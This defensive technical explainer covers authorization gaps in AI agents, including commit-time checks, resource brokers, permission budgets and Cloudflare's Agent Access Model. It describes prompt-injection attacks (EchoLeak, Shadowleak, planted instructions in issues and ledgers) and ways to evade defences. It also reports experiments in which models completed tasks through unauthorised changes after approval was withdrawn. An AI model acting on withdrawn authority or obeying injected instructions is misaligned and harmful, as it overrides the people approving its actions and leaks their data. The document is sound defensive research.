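At 10:00 a finance manager approves an agent's request to pay a supplier £4,000. At 10:01 she learns that the company disputes the invoice, and she withdraws her approval. At 10:02 the agent's queued call reaches the payment service, which checks the agent's token, finds it valid and sends the money.

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. Agents are prone to it because planning, delegation or a wait for human approval can put minutes between the check and the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts only two papers devoted to the problem. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), proposes merging a check and the action after it into a single tool, so that the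 model doesn't spend time thinking between them. But if the approval and the money are in different services, someone can still withdraw the approval between the merged tool's two requests.

Short-lived tokens have a similar limit. A token that expires at 10:03 still works at 10:02, and its expiry doesn't reverse a payment already made. A refund is a new action and may need the supplier's consent.

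### What must still hold when the payment commits

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, moves the decisive check to the moment when a change becomes permanent. The component that makes the change, known as the sink, must find a complete and current justification for it at that moment. The justification has up to five parts:

| Part | In the payment example |
|---|---|
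| Grant | the manager's approval is still in force and covers this exact payment |
| Premises | the invoice is still the version she approved |
| Dependencies | any earlier step, such as a second signature, is complete |
| Binding | the payee, the amount and the operation match what she approved |
| Eligibility | nobody has cancelled this branch of the agent's work |

Every policy must require both the grant and the binding. To check the binding, the sink compares the request's identifier, target, operation and argument hash with the approved ones. If the agent changes £4,000 to £40,000, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies, even though nobody has withdrawn it.

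All the parts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approved version 7 of the invoice, the supplier then issued version 8, and a colleague approved version 8 but later withdrew that approval. A program that checked each part separately could combine the manager's live approval with the version number from the colleague's. Both facts are current, but no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's design prevents this by requiring every signed claim to identify the justification it belongs to. If two people have each validly approved the same payment, one can still withdraw without blocking it.

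A monitor named CommitGate picks a complete justification before the call, and the sink checks it again in the same transaction as the change. Withdrawing an approval at 10:01 therefore stops a payment at 10:02, even if CommitGate's earlier check passed. The design trusts CommitGate, the sink, the policy, and the services that issue approvals and version numbers. It doesn't trust the agent, its prompt or any tool result. The guarantee doesn't cover facts that the policy omits, changes that bypass the sink or information that has already leaked.

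### Reservations, retries and replays

A database can lock an approval and a payment together if it holds both. When they are held by separate services, they can't be locked together, so the approval service issues a short-lived reservation that permits one exact change and carries a single-use number. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the payment.

A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. In a test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was valid until tick 12. The owner withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the sink still accepted the reservation at tick 12. If the finance system had reserved the payment at 10:00 for a little over two minutes, the manager's withdrawal would have come too late to stop it. For a reservation lifetime τ and clocks that are each accurate to within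 ε, the delay from issue to use is at most τ + 2ε. Stopping a payment immediately requires a reservation that the approval service can revoke, or a commit that both services coordinate.

Reservations also make retries safer. If the payment service's reply gets lost and the agent sends the request again, the service detects the used number and rejects the second payment. Without a reservation, an approval may authorise the same change more than once unless the policy declares it single-use or ties it to a version number that the payment changes. Santos-Grueiro proved the single-use property and several others in Lean, but the proofs assume honest issuers and an atomic sink, and they don't cover crash recovery.

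### How agents behaved after losing approval

Real products have had both kinds of failure. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. The vendors have fixed all the reported flaws. In 12 cases, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a later change, such as somebody rewriting an approved script. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories, so the collection is weak evidence of how common these failures are in other products.

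To see whether agents would notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which somebody withdrew approval, or changed a condition it depended on, partway through. The prompt told the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. This table shows how many of 36 runs per model ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorised change, on a path with no protection:

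| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The first column is a partly unfair measure of the models, since their ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even among those 14, GPT went ahead without authority in 8 and Gemma in 13. The status tool mainly helped GPT, which queried it after the change in 34 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet and none for Qwen.

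A notice clearly helps, but it can't help when permission is withdrawn after the agent's last step. The protected version of the service made no unauthorised changes, but this result was almost guaranteed because the sink and the scoring program applied the same rule.

A more informative test compared defences in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. Checking only the ticket's version missed every withdrawal of approval. Rereading both services before the change caught earlier withdrawals but missed every one that came after the reread. CommitGate with a reservation blocked the change in both cases. However, every withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation, so the runs didn't test the period in which a reservation can outlive its approval.

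An agent can continue a task after a service refuses its request. In tests, GPT, Fable and Sonnet ran in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They fixed bugs, then tried to publish the code after losing production approval. A service that checked only the state of the repository published the code all 12 times. The protected service refused, and in 11 of 12 runs without a notice, the agents published to a staging area instead. The staging area had its own approval, and the agents' instructions named it as the fallback.

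The usual measures of success can miss unauthorised completions. When Santos-Grueiro added permission withdrawals to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the official scorer gave full credit for all 13 unauthorised completions on the unprotected path, because it checks only the final database.

CommitGate's checks added less than one millisecond on average to a complete path that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Heavy competition for the same record is a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version that the other 15 reservations named. A finance team would therefore do better to tie approvals to an invoice than to a busy account's balance.

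Santos-Grueiro reports one unfavourable outside result, in which a rival paper's reimplementation of the design produced about 44.5% invalid commits on another system's attack suite. He objects that the test used a different policy and sink, and that the suite includes conditions outside his design. His objection may be right, but it also shows how much the protection depends on which facts the policy's author chose to include.

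### Authority that comes back from a tool call

An agent loses authority in the middle of a task when an approval is withdrawn, and it can gain authority when a tool call succeeds. For example, an agent that buys computing power may receive a server with its own credential, and one that registers with a service may receive an account. The first grant couldn't list these powers exactly, since they didn't exist yet.

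*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that permits an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The price, payment and delivery receipt are all correct, so every check on the purchase passes. But the server comes with an administrator credential and access to external networks, which give the agent far more power than the task allows.

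Their design separates receiving a resource from being able to use it:

1. A broker checks the proposed purchase against the task's grant, then sends it with an identifying key that stays the same on every retry.
2. The server and its credential go into quarantine, a vault that the agent can't read.
3. A resolver asks the provider what the server can actually do, including its roles, its network access and whether anyone can copy or pass on its credential. If the provider can't answer, the resolver assumes a proven upper limit or leaves the server in quarantine.
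4. The broker considers these powers together with everything else active under the same authority. If the combination is acceptable, it activates the server.
5. The agent receives an opaque handle, a reference that works only through the broker and contains no credential.
6. For each use, the broker prepares a single-use permit for one action, target, recipient and purpose. It rechecks everything and uses up the permit at the moment the action takes effect.

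The joint check in step 4 catches problems that a spending limit would miss. An agent could enrol four free workers under four aliases when the policy allows only one. It could also acquire one service that reads sensitive data and another that publishes, each of which would be harmless alone. After a refund, a credential may still work, so it counts against the policy's limit until the provider confirms its destruction or permanently blocks its use.

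If the provider doesn't reply, the broker treats the purchase as unresolved and sends any late delivery to quarantine. If the broker crashes after an action takes effect, a retry returns the original receipt without repeating the action.

Zhu and Wang assume that the attacker controls the agent's planning and all its sub-agents, but can't forge signatures, open the vault or compromise the monitor. Every protected action must also pass through the broker. Hidden provider behaviour and side channels are out of scope.

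### Tests with inert credentials and local containers

The main evaluation used 60 scripted cases covering five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The implementation accepted all 20 legitimate cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separately written checker gave the same result on every case and detected all 89 deliberate alterations to the logs. Like the tests of DelegateGuard's monitor, this evaluation mainly shows that the code follows its own rules, since the credentials were inert and no outside provider took part.

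A more realistic experiment used the parts of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI that send MCP calls. They sent 54 calls, chosen by a script rather than a model, to local test servers. Zhu and Wang then passed 18 of the calls to a broker that controlled Docker containers. Both legitimate cases ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts caused an unauthorised start. The unsafe attempts included changing a container's configuration after inspection and presenting the same start certificate twice.

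The broker used up each permit immediately before it sent Docker the start command. Docker keeps its own records, so using the permit and starting the container weren't one atomic step. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this, and under their rules a check followed by a separate outside call doesn't qualify for the strongest guarantee. The demonstration therefore reduced the gap between check and use but didn't eliminate it.

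### A budget for extra permission

Both designs decide whether a single action or resource is acceptable. An agent that works for hours may need many small extensions of its authority, and repeated requests for approval can cause approval fatigue. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They propose that the agent lease extra permissions, which are counted against a budget.

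The agent always holds a small baseline of authority. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most authority it can acquire without a change of policy. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids dangerous combinations under any circumstances. In the paper's example, one session may never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that can change things or send data outside. A session keeps each of these properties once it has acquired it. After the agent has read private code, the session still counts as sensitive when the lease ends, because the code may still be in the model's context.

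The trusted components are the service that issues credentials, the resources' own access controls, the store of limits and prices, and the log. The model, everything it reads, sub-agents and tool servers may be hostile. Owners are honest but can make mistakes. The threat model excludes a compromised identity provider, misuse by the people who set ceilings and prices, and any credential or channel missing from the declared deployment, such as an old key in a configuration file.

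The price per minute of the extra permissions an agent holds is:

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

The sum covers every extra permission. Its terms are:

- w is the permission's power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- h is 1 for the first request and higher for requests that follow others closely, including refused ones.
- s = 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of three forbidden properties s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the last one.

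The budget b refills at a rate r up to a capacity β. Between empty and full, it changes as db/dt = r − ρ. When it reaches zero, the issuer revokes every extra permission. Read leases also expire after at most 60 minutes, and write leases after at most 20.

Since s and h are never below 1, an agent always pays at least one unit a minute for each unit of power. If e is the total extra power it holds, then over any period from t₀ to t₁:

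∫ e dt ≤ b(t₀) + r(t₁ − t₀) + any top-ups the owner approves

With a full budget of 600 and a refill of 5 units a minute, the limit for an hour is 600 + 300 = 900 power-minutes. Actual use can slightly exceed this because revocation takes time to reach every service.

### Two tasks on one budget

Parkinson and colleagues apply those figures to a coding agent that can already read public issues, which count as untrusted input. A user asks it to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, so the agent's six minutes of reading use 9 units.

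The agent then asks to write to a public repository, which is an outside channel, so s rises to 3. The recent request raises h for the new permission to about 1.22. The price becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes in six minutes and releases both permissions, having spent about 93 units in total. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units.

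In another task, a malicious issue contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute. After eight requests, the price has climbed from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute and the budget is too small for a ninth. The owner receives a single request covering 22 more repositories, which looks odd for an agent that is supposed to be summarising issues. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the issuer revokes all eight permissions. The agent also tries twice to open a public pull request, and the ceiling blocks both attempts.

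The same rules allow a quicker attack. The number of units deducted for a permission depends on how long the agent holds it, and the agent may release it at any time. An agent that started with a full budget, requested one private repository a minute and released each after ten seconds would use about 124 units for all 48 repositories, while the budget refilled by up to 240. The ceiling would still prevent the agent from publishing the code, so it protects against this attack far better than the budget does. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their bound limits exposure, not harm, and they recommend per-use approval or an outright ban where nobody can undo the misuse. The £4,000 payment would belong in that category.

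There are no experimental results yet, so the central idea, that an agent shown the price of each permission will choose less powerful tools, is untested. The worked example comes from a short simulation with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing four conditions: no signal, an instruction to prefer less privilege, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget. Santos-Grueiro's results give some reason for optimism, because a price displayed beside each tool is more like a notice than like a status tool that the agent must remember to query. A hijacked model could ignore the price, but the issuer would still enforce the budget and the ceiling.

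### What each design needs from an ordinary service

| Design | What the resource must offer | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-time authorisation | a check of authority and a change in one atomic step | a withdrawal can arrive between the check and the change |
| Authorisation of acquired resources | a reliable account of a new resource's powers, and atomic use of the permit | the resource stays in quarantine, or an outdated permit takes effect |
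| Elastic least privilege | narrow credentials that the issuer can revoke early | the agent keeps power after its lease ends, or holds more than it pays for |

Few services offer all of this. GitHub can issue an app a token for named repositories and permissions, but the token lasts an hour. A 20-minute write lease therefore requires either revoking the token early or using a proxy that stops forwarding write requests when the lease ends.

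If a payment service has no atomic check, a proxy that stores the approvals and holds the only payment key can also help by locking an approval while it sends the payment. The manager's withdrawal then either takes effect before the payment starts or waits until it has finished. Santos-Grueiro tested such a lock on a local service and found that it made the withdrawal wait for the change, which otherwise went through after the withdrawal.

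The lock doesn't help when the payment request times out, because the proxy can't determine whether the money has moved. Zhu and Wang require the provider to recognise a repeated request by its key and to report the final outcome when asked. If the provider does neither, the proxy must risk either paying twice or not paying at all.

Unreliable information about permissions is harder to work around. Zhu and Wang examined 32 published formats and descriptions from five sources, including MCP, and none supplied all 39 fields that their activation check needs. If a service issues an API key but can't report what the key allows, their broker quarantines the key unless the policy would allow the most powerful key the service might have issued. This is safe, but the agent may be unable to finish its task. An operator who trusts the key's label instead may undermine the budget, because an administrator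 key labelled "read" would use only one-ninth as much of the budget as it should.

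## Cloudflare's Agent Access Model: harmful sequences of permitted actions

A series of permitted actions can do harm even if every permission is current when an agent uses it. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. Copilot is an assistant that answers an employee's questions from the emails and files the employee can read. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security warned Microsoft that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the employee a single email.

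### How EchoLeak used access that Copilot already had

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. The attacker's email contained instructions worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included a web address that encoded confidential details. The program displaying the answer contacted that address without a click from the employee, which sent the details to the attacker.

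Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, published an advisory on 11 June and reported no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). The scores differ partly because only Microsoft's counts the flaw as affecting resources beyond the vulnerable component's security scope.

Removing Copilot's stored credentials would not by itself have prevented the leak, because the attacker never obtained a key. Copilot read the documents with the employee's permission to answer the employee's question, so a broker would have had good reason to approve each read. The final request needed no credential, because anyone can contact a public web server. Limiting which sources Copilot combined would have helped more. Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack fails if Copilot never uses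 emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling forbids much the same combination within one session.

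Attacks can send data out from different places. In EchoLeak, the outbound request came from the employee's own program. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. In that attack, the request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the records of the victim's browser or computer. A monitor in only one of these places could miss the other attack.

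### Judging an action by what came before it

A policy engine that evaluates only the current call must return the same decision for "send this email" whether the agent has read nothing or an entire archive of contracts. It needs the history of the task to distinguish the two cases.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in August 2026, makes that history part of every decision. Each action has to fit the agent's identity, its authorised task and what the task has already touched. A task includes all the work in one run, so a read by one sub-agent affects the others. A later run of the same job is a new task. The Agent Access Model (AAM) is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no implementation or measurements. Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells the kind of network and computing platform that could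 run these controls.

AAM has four active controls, shown in the first four rows of the table, and two supporting systems outside the request path. Each part depends on something working correctly, though Silverlock doesn't list trusted components.

| Part | What it does | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Broker | issues a credential that expires no later than the task | the system that starts the task to name the right person and job |
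| Task-Scoped Access Engine | checks each action against the task's limits | the task template, and adapters that describe requests accurately |
| Mediation Layer | enforces decisions at the harness and the network | the deployment to leave no route around either |
| Trust Ratchet | removes capabilities after a declared event | the classification of data, and confirmations from the enforcement points |
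| Agent Activity Log | records what the controls observed | the controls to report complete events |
| Grant Review Loop | proposes changes to the templates for future tasks | the log, and the policy owner who approves changes |

The Identity Broker uses DPoP, the standard that Hartman chose for CB4A, but the harness holds the private key and the model never receives it. A DPoP proof covers a request's HTTP method and URL but not its body or the tool's arguments, so a valid proof could accompany an altered request. AAM therefore requires the adapter to freeze the complete request, have the Access Engine approve it and then send it unchanged. After approval, a dishonest adapter could still add a recipient, as postmark-mcp did.

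The Access Engine starts from a template that someone writes once for each kind of task. When a task begins, the engine keeps only the permissions that the template, the person and the agent service all have, then applies the resource owners' rules. Later events can remove permissions but never add them. If K₀ is the initial set and Kₜ is the set after t events, then K₀ ⊇ K₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Kₜ, and the agent may take only actions in Kₜ. With templates, the company doesn't have to convert each user's request into a new grant, which is where DelegateGuard was most fragile. Templates suit routine tasks, such as a nightly job, better than requests nobody has made before.

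The Mediation Layer checks tool calls in the harness and connections at the network, so a bug in one check doesn't automatically defeat the other. The harness can distinguish a read from an update, while the network check may have access to little more than the destination. Both checks depend on the same policy and the same record of the task's state, so an attacker who corrupted that record could cause both to make wrong decisions.

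The log doesn't rely on the model's account of its own behaviour, since an attacker can influence that account. The Grant Review Loop searches the log for permissions that tasks never use and for refusals that repeatedly block legitimate work. Neither is conclusive, because an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. A person therefore has to approve each change, and no change expands the permissions of a task that is already running.

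### The Trust Ratchet

A policy lists in advance which events count as protected, such as reading a customer's contract, and which capabilities each event removes. When one occurs, the ratchet works in this order:

1. The harness receives the contract but keeps it away from the model.
2. A central store moves the task to a new, more restricted state.
3. Every enforcement point stops using the old state, discards any cached decisions and confirms the change. The harness cancels or finishes calls in progress, and the network closes or rechecks open connections.
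4. Once all the confirmations have arrived, the harness releases the contract to the model.

If a confirmation is late or missing, the model doesn't receive the contract. Sub-agents may be working in parallel, and if the contract arrived before the restriction took effect, one of them could send it through an open connection.

Nobody, including a person who approves requests, can restore a removed capability during the task. Work that needs the capability must begin as a newly authorised task in a fresh, isolated environment. If protected data goes into the new task, that task starts in the restricted state unless an authorised step lowers the data's classification. Without this rule, an agent could escape the restriction by restarting with the contract in its prompt.

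If an agent had already read outside text and could publish, Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling would block it from reading the private data. The ratchet lets the agent read the data but removes its ability to publish.

### Five operations and six flows

Suppose an agent can read three stores: public documentation, the team's tickets and confidential contracts. It can also post to the team's internal channel and email an outside supplier. These five permitted operations allow six flows (3 × 2) from a source to a destination. The company wants to prevent only the flow from the contracts to the supplier.

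A fixed list of permitted operations can't block a harmful sequence without also blocking legitimate uses of the same operations. Forbidding the agent to read contracts would also stop it from discussing them in the internal channel. Forbidding email would stop it from sending the supplier a ticket or a page of documentation. Flows also multiply faster than operations. With 20 stores and 10 outbound tools, there are 30 operations but 200 flows from a store to a tool.

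If reading a contract is a protected event that removes the email tool, the flows change as follows:

| Source | Team channel | Email to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | stays open | closes, although it is harmless |
| Tickets | stays open | closes, although it is harmless |
| Contracts | stays open | closes, as intended |

The ratchet blocks three flows to stop one. After reading a contract, the agent can't even email the supplier a link to the public documentation. It can complete all five legitimate flows if it sends its emails before reading the contract, so its usefulness depends on the order in which it acts. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction to open a contract early, which would disable email for the rest of the task without leaking anything.

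The same difficulty affects Silverlock's own example. Each night, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance channel. It can also open a support case with the processor for defined exceptions. The report is protected, so when it arrives the ratchet closes both the connection to the processor and the support tool. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the request, and the network blocks a direct connection.

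This stops the attack, but the agent would normally find an exception by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it has lost the support tool. It could use the tool if the report failed to arrive, but not if a payment didn't match. For a mismatch, someone would have to authorise a new task and approve a version of the data that is safe to send to the processor.

Silverlock closes the connection to the processor even though the agent used it only to collect a report. This is sensible because a request for data can also carry data out, for instance in a search term. A company that counts its outbound tools should therefore include every read from an outside service. EchoLeak shows that it should also count the answer on the employee's screen. AAM's network controls cover traffic from the agent's side, but in that attack the employee's own program made the request that leaked the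 data, so a policy would also have to treat links in an answer as a way for data to leave.

The finance summary has a fixed format with a status and some totals but no free text. This greatly limits how much stolen data it can carry, though ten nine-digit totals could still pass 90 digits, enough for eleven eight-digit account numbers, to anyone who reads the channel. A hijacked agent might also report that the accounts match when they don't. The ratchet mainly defends against disclosure, and a false summary doesn't need to disclose anything.

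### What Microsoft's toolkit checks

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against fixed rules before it runs. In April 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that the toolkit didn't yet correlate individually permitted calls that could together form an attack. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and post to Slack, and can therefore publish the customer list in a public channel.

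The document suggests limiting the number of tool calls and blocking messages that match known patterns. A call limit won't stop a leak that takes two calls, and pattern matching can miss reworded or encoded data. The toolkit also doesn't track the credentials an agent keeps from one task to the next, whereas a credential from AAM's Identity Broker expires when its task ends.

By June 2026 Microsoft had added a policy layer, still in public preview. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes checks at eight points in an agent's loop, including before a tool runs and before the model reads the result. The policy can consider earlier calls and the sensitivity of what the agent has read. Microsoft shows why this matters with a case very close to the weekly post, in which using a Slack token to post a summary is fine until the agent has read a confidential document.

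The new layer keeps no history. The application around the agent must record what has happened, send that record with every check and enforce the decision. If the application leaves the contract out of the record, the session appears harmless and the policy may allow the email. The layer refuses a call when it encounters an error, but a missing entry doesn't necessarily cause one. AAM keeps the task's state in a shared store, so it doesn't depend on each application to supply the history. This is safer but requires more infrastructure.

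The toolkit can therefore apply rules about sequences if the application supplies the facts, but it doesn't reconstruct the sequence itself. In September 2026, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, still listed the failure to correlate sequences among the project's documented limits and cited no production deployments.

### Labels and summaries

These rules depend on knowing which data is sensitive. AAM requires a task with unclassified inputs to start restricted or not start. If the sensitivity of a reply depends on its contents, the harness must hold the whole reply until something has classified it. Silverlock doesn't specify how to classify data accurately. A contract saved in the documentation folder would go to the model as harmless text, and the email tool would remain open.

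Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that label each piece of data a tool returns with whether it is trusted and who may read it. An extended version of GitHub's MCP server labels everything from a public repository "public" and "untrusted", and everything from a private one "private" and "trusted". This rule is easy to apply but too simple, because private data can contain untrusted text. The planted note in Silverlock's example was in a private ledger, and an outsider's text can also reach a private repository, for instance if an employee pastes in a customer's message.

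More precise labels take more work. Microsoft's experimental gateway needs an output format, a labelling function and a policy for every tool on a new server, although a built-in policy may be enough. For a server with 30 tools, somebody would have to write and maintain at least 30 output formats and 30 labelling functions.

When a model rewrites text, Microsoft's prototypes give the result the strictest combination of its sources' labels. If Alex and Priya may read one email, and Alex and Marco may read another, then only Alex may read a reply based on both, and the agent needs approval to send it to Marco. Approval is required even if the reply contains nothing from the first email, because the software can't determine which source the model used.

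Once the model has received a contract, AAM applies the restriction to everything the task does instead of tracking individual sentences, so rewording the contract doesn't help an attacker. This is simpler and probably more reliable than tracing a summary to its sources, but it can't distinguish a copied contract clause from a public link.

It also can't determine what a shared agent may tell each user. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that reuses Alice's answer for Bob leaks the figures. Silverlock considers this unsolved and limits AAM to tasks with one authority fixed at the start. Microsoft's reader lists address part of the problem, because a policy can compare them with a channel's members before the agent posts. However, the experimental version for GitHub's Copilot command-line agent covers only selected tools.

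### Collusion across tasks

Two tasks can also do together what neither could do alone. On Monday, one task reads a contract and posts the main terms to the team's channel, as its rules allow. On Tuesday, another task reads the channel and emails the terms to the supplier. This second task still has its email tool because it has never opened a contract. The agents needn't intend to collude, since a planted instruction in each task would be enough.

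AAM checks the prompts, stored memory and other inputs that a task receives at the start, which should catch data passed directly from Monday's task to Tuesday's. This check does not cover the channel, because Tuesday's task reads it later, as an ordinary source. The company could classify every place that restricted tasks write to as protected, but reading the channel would then disable email too, and the restriction would gradually spread to more of the company's shared spaces.

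The Activity Log connects each action to the person it was done for, so an investigator could find both tasks afterwards. Matching patterns across agents, as Hartman proposes, might catch them sooner. For payments and purchases, Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a more direct remedy, which is to tie a limit to a business record such as an invoice number, so that the limit holds however many runs an agent starts. This would stop two tasks from paying the same invoice, but it wouldn't help much with the contract, because copied information has no single record to lock.

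### The cost of blocking too much

Silverlock accepts that broad rules will stop harmless work along with attacks, and treats these refusals as evidence for improving the next template. But a team under pressure may instead declare fewer events protected. Splitting a job into smaller tasks may work better, with one task that reads contracts and another that emails suppliers, provided nothing sensitive passes between them. If a single task must do both, the company could hold outgoing messages for review, much as GitHub Agentic Workflows stages its writes.

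Silverlock gives no figures for how often the ratchet would interrupt legitimate work or how long the confirmations would delay a task. A trial on one agent could measure both. He recommends starting with a single limited job, such as the nightly reconciliation, and giving it a task-scoped credential, checks on its tool calls and network traffic, and the Activity Log. These first steps don't include the ratchet, so a company that stopped there would have removed the standing key, but its agent could still read a ledger and send the contents through any outbound tool the template allowed.
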